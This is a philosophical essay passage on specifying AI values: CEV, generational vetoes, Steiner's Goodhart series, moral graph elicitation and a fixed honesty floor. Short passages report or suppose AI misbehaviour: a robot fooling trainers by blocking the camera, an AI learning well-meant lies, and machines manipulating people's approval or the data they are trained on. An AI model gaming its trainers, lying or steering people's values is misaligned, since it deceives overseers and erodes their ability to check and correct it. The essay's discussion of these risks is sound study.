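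Any method of counting must also handle members who wish the others harm. One way to combine conflicting wishes is to have delegates bargain in an imaginary parliament. In one version, a random delegate becomes dictator if they can't agree. In 2023 Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to this version. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as a good outcome is good. If bargaining fails, the expected value for the other 99% is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than getting nothing. The 1% can therefore demand everything in exchange for not creating hell. Reruns with open membership would give such a group time to grow to 1%.

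### Should the past have a veto?

Yudkowsky asks whether "the past [should] have a veto over the future" by imagining Americans of 1800 looking at America in 2000. Their disgust at interracial marriage is a good reason to deny them one. He adds that some of them would also object to the procedure. They would be horrified that federal law had forced every state to treat black people as people, instead of letting the whites in each state vote on it.

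That complaint concerns who is included. About one American in six was enslaved in 1800, and a CEV machine built that year would have extrapolated them along with their owners. Including them would have removed one of the worst features of the past's judgment before anyone learned or reflected on anything. It wouldn't have removed the disgust at interracial marriage, which was very common among people who could vote.

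Yudkowsky's answer is to extrapolate people until they see what is wrong with their own time. He suggests that we may one day be as horrified by some ordinary practice as we now are by slavery. His candidates include sending children to school, keeping chimpanzees in cages and buying mass-manufactured tools. If only the extrapolated versions of the people of 1800 had held a veto, they might have approved of marriages that disgusted the actual people.

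But this protects the future only as far as the extrapolation goes. If it had stopped too early, idealized Americans of 1800 would have blocked changes that later Americans rightly valued. Rerunning the extrapolation removes that risk, because the people of 2000 speak for themselves, but it leaves the people of 1800 with no protection if their descendants get worse.

Parfit described a man who feared this about himself. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having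 ceased to exist.

Suppose that in middle age he asks her to revoke it. She may well feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that the man in front of her can't release her from it. A one-time specification puts the machine in the wife's position. It would stay bound to the people of 2050, and the people of 2150 couldn't release it.

The example is persuasive partly because most of us like the young man's plan. A cruel young landlord might also fear growing soft, and make his wife promise never to let him give anything away. If at fifty he wanted to help the peasants, few people would want her to keep that promise. The order of events is the same in both stories, so the young socialist's authority can't come from being the earlier self. It might come from the merits of his ideals, or from the way he lost them, for instance through years of flattery and comfort.

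Generations also differ from stages of one man's life. The nobleman is at least giving up his own estate, while the people of 2050 would bind people who never agreed to anything. Yudkowsky would leave some key decisions to those now living because, he argues, the six billion people of 2004 "carry the seed complexity" from which a far larger future will grow. That gives them a reason to protect what later people will need to think for themselves, such as curiosity and sympathy. It is a much weaker reason for letting them decide whether later people may live for five hundred years.

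The people of 2150 have the advantage of living with the decision, and they will usually know more about its effects. But their approval, if the machine caused it, is poor evidence. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people are better off afterwards as judged by themselves. A nudge that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist would pass that test, because he would judge the result by his new beliefs.

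The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied in 2022 with a stricter test: people must judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. This protects Bob, since he objects beforehand. Applied to generations, though, the test would let earlier generations veto changes that later ones would welcome, because the voters of 1800 would have refused many changes that their descendants were glad of.

### Weighing one generation against another

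A compromise would give some weight to both. Several philosophers, including Paul, doubt that anyone can choose rationally when the choice will change the values it is based on. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), as Carroll and colleagues summarize it, argues that a person can choose rationally by taking a weighted average of what her different selves value.

Suppose the people of 2050 would rate a ban on life extension at 10 and permission at 4, while the people of 2150 would rate the ban at 2 and permission at 9. If both generations have equal weight, the ban averages 6 and permission averages 6.5, so the machine permits the treatments. The ban wins if the earlier generation has more than about 54% of the weight.

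Pettigrew's approach has the advantage that neither generation can ignore the other. The people of 2150 would prevail only if they wanted permission strongly enough to outweigh the objections of the people of 2050. It also makes the disagreement explicit, since anyone who favours the earlier or the later generation has to say by how much.

But weights that look reasonable can produce plans that nobody carries out. If each generation gives itself 60% of the weight and the other generation 40%, the ban wins by 6.8 to 6 in 2050, and the machine starts to build a society around ordinary lifespans. In 2150 permission wins by 7 to 5.2, and the machine abandons the work. Carroll and colleagues raise this objection to weights that people reassess at each decision. Fixing the weights in 2050 would avoid this problem, but would let the people of 2050 decide how much everyone else counts.

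Giving every generation an equal share also causes trouble, because the first generation's weight falls from half when there are two generations to a tenth when there are ten. A protection that mattered to the first generation would gradually lose its force even if nobody had found anything wrong with it.

The ratings also have to mean the same thing in different centuries. People in 2150 may give a 9 to something they like only mildly, which people in 2050 would have rated a 6. If the 9 should count as a 6, permission scores only 5 under equal weights, and the ban wins. Paul found Pettigrew's framework unconvincing. Carroll and colleagues regard it as real progress but doubt that one can cleanly separate the weights from the values. For example, Bob's dislike of conspiracy theories already includes a view about how much his happy, deluded future self should count.

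Averaging doesn't remove the incentive to influence people either. With equal weights, the machine can score at most 6.5 with the two generations as they are. If it could raise the people of 2150 to rate the ban at 10, as their ancestors did, it would score 10 by imposing the ban, and both generations would approve.

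## Objectives that name a way of improving instead of an endpoint

A machine that serves the people of 2050, the people of 2150 or an average of the two acts on what people want at some date. Designers could try to avoid choosing a date by giving the machine a way of improving people's values without specifying the final values. If every change between 2050 and 2150 were a real improvement, the people of 2150 would have better values, and nobody would need to weigh one generation against the other.

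An objective that names a way of improving needs a standard for what counts as improvement. Otherwise it permits any change, including a slow slide into cruelty. But the designers then have to specify that standard, and a mistake in it could last as long as a mistake in any other goal.

### What the Greeks should have asked for

On Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines someone who concludes that giving a machine any inflexible goal would be as stupid as giving it the ancient Greeks' goal of glorious deaths in battle. This person says the machine "has to be able to change and grow". Yudkowsky then asks what the Greeks ought to have written instead. He points out that not every change is an improvement, since a machine that changed at random might end up preferring paperclips.

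Naming the endpoint doesn't work either. A programmer who counts only movement towards liberal democratic values as progress assumes that she knows where progress leads, as would a Greek who measured it by courage in battle. The programmer would probably want to adjust her definition after a few more conversations, and Yudkowsky asks whether she would like to be stuck with her first version a million years later. The Greeks also couldn't simply tell the machine to do what is right, because "right" is only a word and doesn't give the machine a question it can compute.

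His own answer is a criterion that the Greeks could have written down without knowing the result. The machine would accept changes in moral belief that come from learning new facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. He calls these valid directions of progress.

A Greek might think that death in battle is the best end for a young man, partly because he expects poets to sing about it forever. Then he learns that people forget most such deaths within a century. He hears a widow argue that the city got the glory while she was left with the grief. He also realizes that much of his enthusiasm comes from a fear of looking like a coward. Any of these might change his mind, even though the criterion doesn't mention peace. But he might take in all three and still admire death in battle. He would still meet the criterion, so it can't guarantee that the Greeks would end up with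 values we would like.

Yudkowsky accepts the second half of the dilemma, since his criterion is a standard. How much that criterion determines depends on whether it is used to evaluate sets of values or the changes from one set to another.

Suppose designers list 1,000 possible sets of values and specify, for some pairs, which of the two is better. If no series of improvements leads back to an earlier set, a machine that makes only improvements can make at most 999 before it has to stop at a set with nothing better on the list. The designers have therefore fixed one or more endpoints, even if they never worked out what those were. With an unlimited list, the improvements might go on forever, but the ranking would still determine which changes were allowed.

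Yudkowsky's criterion concerns how a person's views change, without specifying where they should end up. A woman might turn against life extension when she learns how crowded cities would become, then turn back when she learns that birth rates have fallen. Both changes meet the criterion, so it can't be a ranking of her two positions. Either change would fail if a drug had caused it.

A standard for steps may permit a long series of acceptable changes that ends somewhere dreadful, just as the rules of chess allow very bad games. The result may also depend on the order in which people hear things. The dilemma therefore shows that anyone who proposes a process should explain what stays fixed, who may change it and how people would notice a bad change, though it doesn't show that every process has a hidden endpoint.

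### Steiner's case against true values

Charlie Steiner, a writer on AI alignment, thinks the search for an endpoint begins with a mistaken picture of people. His series of posts *Reducing Goodhart*, begun in 2021, starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a good measure tends to stop being good when somebody aims at it. The last post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, gives the example of trainers who reward dolphins for each piece of trash they bring in, so the dolphins learn to tear the trash into smaller pieces.

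Steiner denies that we have true values for an AI to copy, whereas the usual worry is that a machine will learn a slightly wrong copy of them, then push the world into a state where the copy and the original conflict. Steiner sees people as physical systems, and "what she wants" as part of a model that somebody makes of a person. One observer might say that a reluctant addict wants heroin, and another that he doesn't want it but suffers from a compulsion, even if they agree on everything he has ever done.

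Steiner would have the machine learn how people want it to model them. An addict who insists that his craving is not part of him is expressing what Steiner calls a meta-preference, a preference about how others should understand his preferences. Designers would then look for ways of developing people's values that people themselves consider good, in the ordinary sense of the word. This is circular, because the machine needs some method of understanding people before it can learn which method they prefer. Steiner accepts the circularity and thinks meta-preferences need no deeper justification.

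CEV is similarly circular, since it extrapolates people "as we wish that extrapolated". But Steiner expects much less from distant extrapolation. He thinks the notion of human preferences breaks down in strange states of the world, where different models of our preferences begin to disagree. He regards this breakdown as bad and thinks there is no "indescribable heavenworld" in such states. If an idealized self with a brain the size of a galaxy recommended a universe of light patterns, he would want the machine to avoid that outcome.

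Such caution need not have stopped the Greeks from freeing their slaves, even though a city without slaves would have been very unfamiliar to them. Steiner fears that people will no longer have recognizable preferences, and freeing a slave makes his preferences easier to see. But if someone made a million slightly altered copies of him, it might be unclear what "he" wanted. Five-hundred-year lives fall somewhere in between. A commenter adds that new technology sometimes makes *every* option unfamiliar, and then a rule of avoiding unfamiliar states gives no guidance.

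Steiner's approach fixes the machine's starting method for recognizing people and learning from them. People could revise nearly everything else by expressing meta-preferences, provided the method was good enough to register them. The problems he lists as unsolved include how simple the starting method could be and how the machine should turn people's meta-preferences into changes to its own method.

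Steiner relies partly on supervisors to notice bad changes. If an AI started altering its surroundings in ways that undermined human agency, they would have to notice and stop it. He knows this is fragile. In one experiment, a robot being trained to pick up a ball fooled its trainers by putting its hand between the ball and the camera. Alternatively, a machine that reasons as people do, but faster and for longer, might recognize the danger itself. Steiner worries that if designers enhance such reasoning very far, its conclusions may stop reflecting the values of the people it imitates. Designers would also have to define "better" reasoning, and for that he would again consult meta-preferences.

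The critic who compared CEV to extrapolating a robot vacuum cleaner also pointed out that someone has to choose where the process starts and how it runs, and needs some basis for choosing. Steiner faces this problem too, but his approach makes the choice less demanding. If there are no true values to find, the designers don't need the one starting point that leads to them, and several may be acceptable. But whether a method is acceptable depends on whether people approve of it, and a machine that influences people can also influence which methods they approve of. The designers would therefore have to protect meta-preferences as carefully as any other wish.

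### Asking people which values are wiser

Researchers have tried a small part of such a process on real people. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a method called moral graph elicitation. It begins with a difficult question a user might ask a chatbot, such as what a Christian girl should do if she is considering an abortion. A language model interviews each participant about what matters in answering her, and their answers become a "values card".

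The cards have to be more specific than "freedom" or "tradition". Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, the researchers define a value as a criterion that people use in choosing and that isn't merely instrumental. If you are choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend, wanting a place quiet enough for a close conversation expresses one of your values, but needing the place to be open doesn't. In the abortion case, the criterion on one participant's card might be whether the answer helps the girl make her own choice, and on another's, whether it helps her find people with more life experience.

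Participants then compare pairs of cards and judge which value is wiser in that situation. The researchers record each judgment as a link from one card to the wiser one, and these links form the moral graph. They intended the graph as a target for training a model, but left the training for later work.

They tested the method on a representative sample of 500 Americans with three deliberately divisive questions. Of the participants, 89.1% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ended up at the top of the graph, although nobody had told participants to treat those women as experts.

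That last result is the most relevant here. Yudkowsky disliked giving extra weight to wise people because the programmers would have to decide who was wise. In this trial the participants assigned the weight themselves, often to values that came from relevant experience. The satisfaction figures are weaker evidence of improvement, because they show only that most people liked the process. A representative sample of Greek citizens might have put glory at the top of their graph and felt just as well represented.

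The comparisons needn't lead to a single wisest value, either. Suppose a third of participants rank three values A, B, C from wisest to least wise, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then judge A wiser than B, two-thirds B wiser than C, and two-thirds C wiser than A, so no value is at the top.

Arbital discusses the same pattern in one person, who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Yudkowsky thinks a machine could still help her. It could offer all three toppings at once, or work out what she would ask for if she learned that her preferences were circular. If her answer would depend heavily on how someone explained the circle, the machine could let her choose her own topping and only make sure the pizza wasn't poisonous. A circular moral graph would also need a rule like these, and the participants'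 judgments alone wouldn't supply one.

Edelman has since distinguished norms from values, which complicates using a single graph for everyone. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, a podcast interview, he describes norms as what a community considers appropriate, so the norms of journalism differ between publications. Values concern what makes a life meaningful, which differs from person to person. Asking which value is wiser for a *situation* may then leave out something about the person in it.

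A single moral graph also contains only values that somebody already holds. To turn it into a process of improvement, researchers would have to repeat the interviews with people who had lived with the earlier answers. New participants could then add cards and reverse old links. The definition of a value, the question about wisdom, the situations and the population would stay fixed unless the organization running the interviews changed them.

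Klingefjord and colleagues want the graph to be open to inspection, so a reader could compare the graphs for two years and see which links had reversed. It would be harder to tell whether a reversal was an improvement. If a chatbot trained on the first graph kept praising one value to its users, the second graph might record the chatbot's influence as growing wisdom. The researchers require that the target be hard for a well-funded outsider to influence, but the chatbot isn't an outsider.

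### A fixed floor

Some researchers think human values are too unreliable to let any process work on them without limits. In the workshop paper *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose a floor that no population's preferences may override. They would train an AI to solve its user's problem competently while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Above the floor, the AI could adapt its language and manners to local custom, and its advice could reflect real disagreements, such as whether to favor economic growth or conservation.

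They cite surveys to support their distrust. Roughly 30% of adults worldwide believe that bringing up a child properly requires physical punishment. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of respondents say that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. An AI that faithfully represented such views would help preserve them, including in places where people say they want honest officials.

They argue that the floor differs from other values because people can check each part of it against something other than preferences. People can score forecasts against events and medical advice against health, and compare the confidence an AI expresses with the probabilities inside the model. They can test lawfulness by checking whether authorities apply rules predictably and to everyone. A change in public opinion wouldn't change the results of these tests.

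People could still revise the floor. Developers would publish each version with their reasons, and researchers, regulators and affected communities could challenge it. Auditors would check whether versions of an AI adapted to different groups still met it. Kazeev and Phan also expect the floor's standard of honesty to rise, though the floor sets no date for this. At present, an assistant may write a persuasive sales pitch but shouldn't invent a customer's testimonial. Developers could enforce honesty more strictly as institutions allowed.

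The floor probably wouldn't have helped the Greeks much. An Athenian who asked how to run a silver mine with slave labour could have received advice that was accurate, honest, competent and lawful. The user's goal determines what counts as competent advice, and Kazeev and Phan treat the choice of a disputed goal as a legitimate difference of values. Accurate advice would have deprived the mine owner of some bad arguments, such as the claim that some people are slaves by nature. The requirement of lawfulness might have protected him, because helping a slave to escape was illegal.

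They anticipate part of this objection. They don't equate the rule of law with obedience to every statute, and they say that an AI need not carry out every lawful request. But deciding which lawful requests it should refuse would then require something other than the four principles. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that it chilled him how recently black Americans had ridden at the back of the bus. Officials can enforce a segregation law predictably, so what is wrong with it won't show up in a test of predictability.

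He also had a general argument against short lists of principles. If human values had 245 components and ten commandments captured the first ten perfectly, a machine that pursued only those ten would disregard the other 235. It might keep people safe by taking away their liberty. This argument is weaker against a list of prohibitions, which leaves people free to pursue the other components. Prohibitions work for today's assistants, whose users supply the goals, but a machine that had to decide what to do with the whole human future would also need some source of goals.

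Comparing their floor with CEV, Kazeev and Phan point out that extrapolating people who "knew more" and "thought faster" presupposes accuracy and competence. They disagree with CEV over honesty and lawfulness. An AI that developers graded only on outcomes might learn that exaggerating a treatment's benefits makes patients more likely to continue it. If idealized humanity approved of such well-meant lies, a CEV machine would tell them, but an AI bound by the floor never would.

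A defender of CEV can ask why programmers should forbid a lie that idealized humanity would allow. Kazeev and Phan's main argument is that honesty is useful for almost any set of goals, but this argument is weakest in the case they want to forbid, where a lie serves everyone's goals better. A stronger reason is that people depend on a machine's honest reports to find out how its values and theirs are changing. If the machine may lie whenever it predicts that people would approve on reflection, they lose much of their ability to check that prediction.

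### Many places to settle

*Positive Alignment* specifies less about which values are good and more about who decides. The paper, co-written by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, compares most current safety work to the older psychology that studied mental illness. Removing a patient's symptoms doesn't show what a good life for her would be. Similarly, the paper argues, an AI can avoid every listed harm without helping anyone flourish.

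They picture AI behaviour as movement over a landscape. Safety training pushes a system away from bad regions, and positive alignment would also draw it towards "positive attractors", stable patterns of behaviour that help people live well. Since the system settles at an attractor, this isn't purely a direction of improvement. But they allow for many attractors to suit different people and situations, and they don't want an AI to impose one idea of the good life. Someone who shares MacAskill's doubt that people will converge could accept this picture more easily than one with a single destination.

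Under this proposal, AI systems must remain safe and cooperative, and people must keep the authority to decide what the systems pursue on their behalf. The goals people choose can change. One user might ask an AI to hold her to her long-term plan to write a book, even on evenings when she would rather watch television. Another might want a system that simply follows instructions. The proposal distinguishes guidance that a person has authorized from goals that a company defines for her.

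Authorization is a helpful test at first but becomes weaker over time. After five years of encouragement, the woman who asked for help with her book may authorize things that would have alarmed her at the beginning. *Positive Alignment* proposes spreading oversight among many legitimate institutions so that no single one controls everybody's values. A bad change in one community might then be easier to notice because its neighbours hadn't made it. That advantage would largely disappear if all the communities used the same few models and drifted in the same direction.

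### What CEV already contains

A defender of CEV can reply that Yudkowsky's 2004 essay already described a way of improving instead of an endpoint, although the phrase about valid directions of progress comes from the later Arbital article. The essay's conditions are comparatives (people know *more*, think *faster* and grow up *farther* together), and none of them specifies where to stop. One of Yudkowsky's stated aims is to "encapsulate moral growth", and he wanted to allow for humankind outgrowing the programmers' philosophy in a few million years.

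The reply also covers changes to the standard itself. Steiner wants people to influence how a machine understands them, and Kazeev and Phan would let people challenge a published floor. Yudkowsky's renormalization already lets extrapolated people replace the method of extrapolation.

CEV does not have to begin with a description of the ideal society, because an objective can name a way of improving instead. More importantly, the improvement in CEV happens largely in the machine's model of people, before anyone has lived with the result, whereas moral graphs and user-authored flourishing depend on changes in actual people. Those changes are slower and more exposed to the influence of advertisers, fashion and the AI itself, but actual people can ask one another why they changed their minds.

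If the Greeks built a CEV machine, their extrapolated selves might lose interest in glorious deaths, either because they had heard the widow's argument or because the machine's model left out part of their sense of honour. On Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines such a result horrifying the Greeks. Like a Last Judge, they couldn't tell from their horror which explanation was true. He also warns against letting a project redefine CEV a dozen times until the result looks acceptable. The project would probably stop at the first version whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

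The Greeks could judge the result better if the machine recorded the facts and arguments that changed each extrapolated mind. They could check the facts and debate the arguments, perhaps over several generations. They might still reject a sound conclusion, but they would be relying on more than their first reaction. However, Yudkowsky warns that looking at the internals of a CEV algorithm could be dangerous. If the Greeks avoided that risk, they would have to judge the machine's standard of progress from its conclusions alone.
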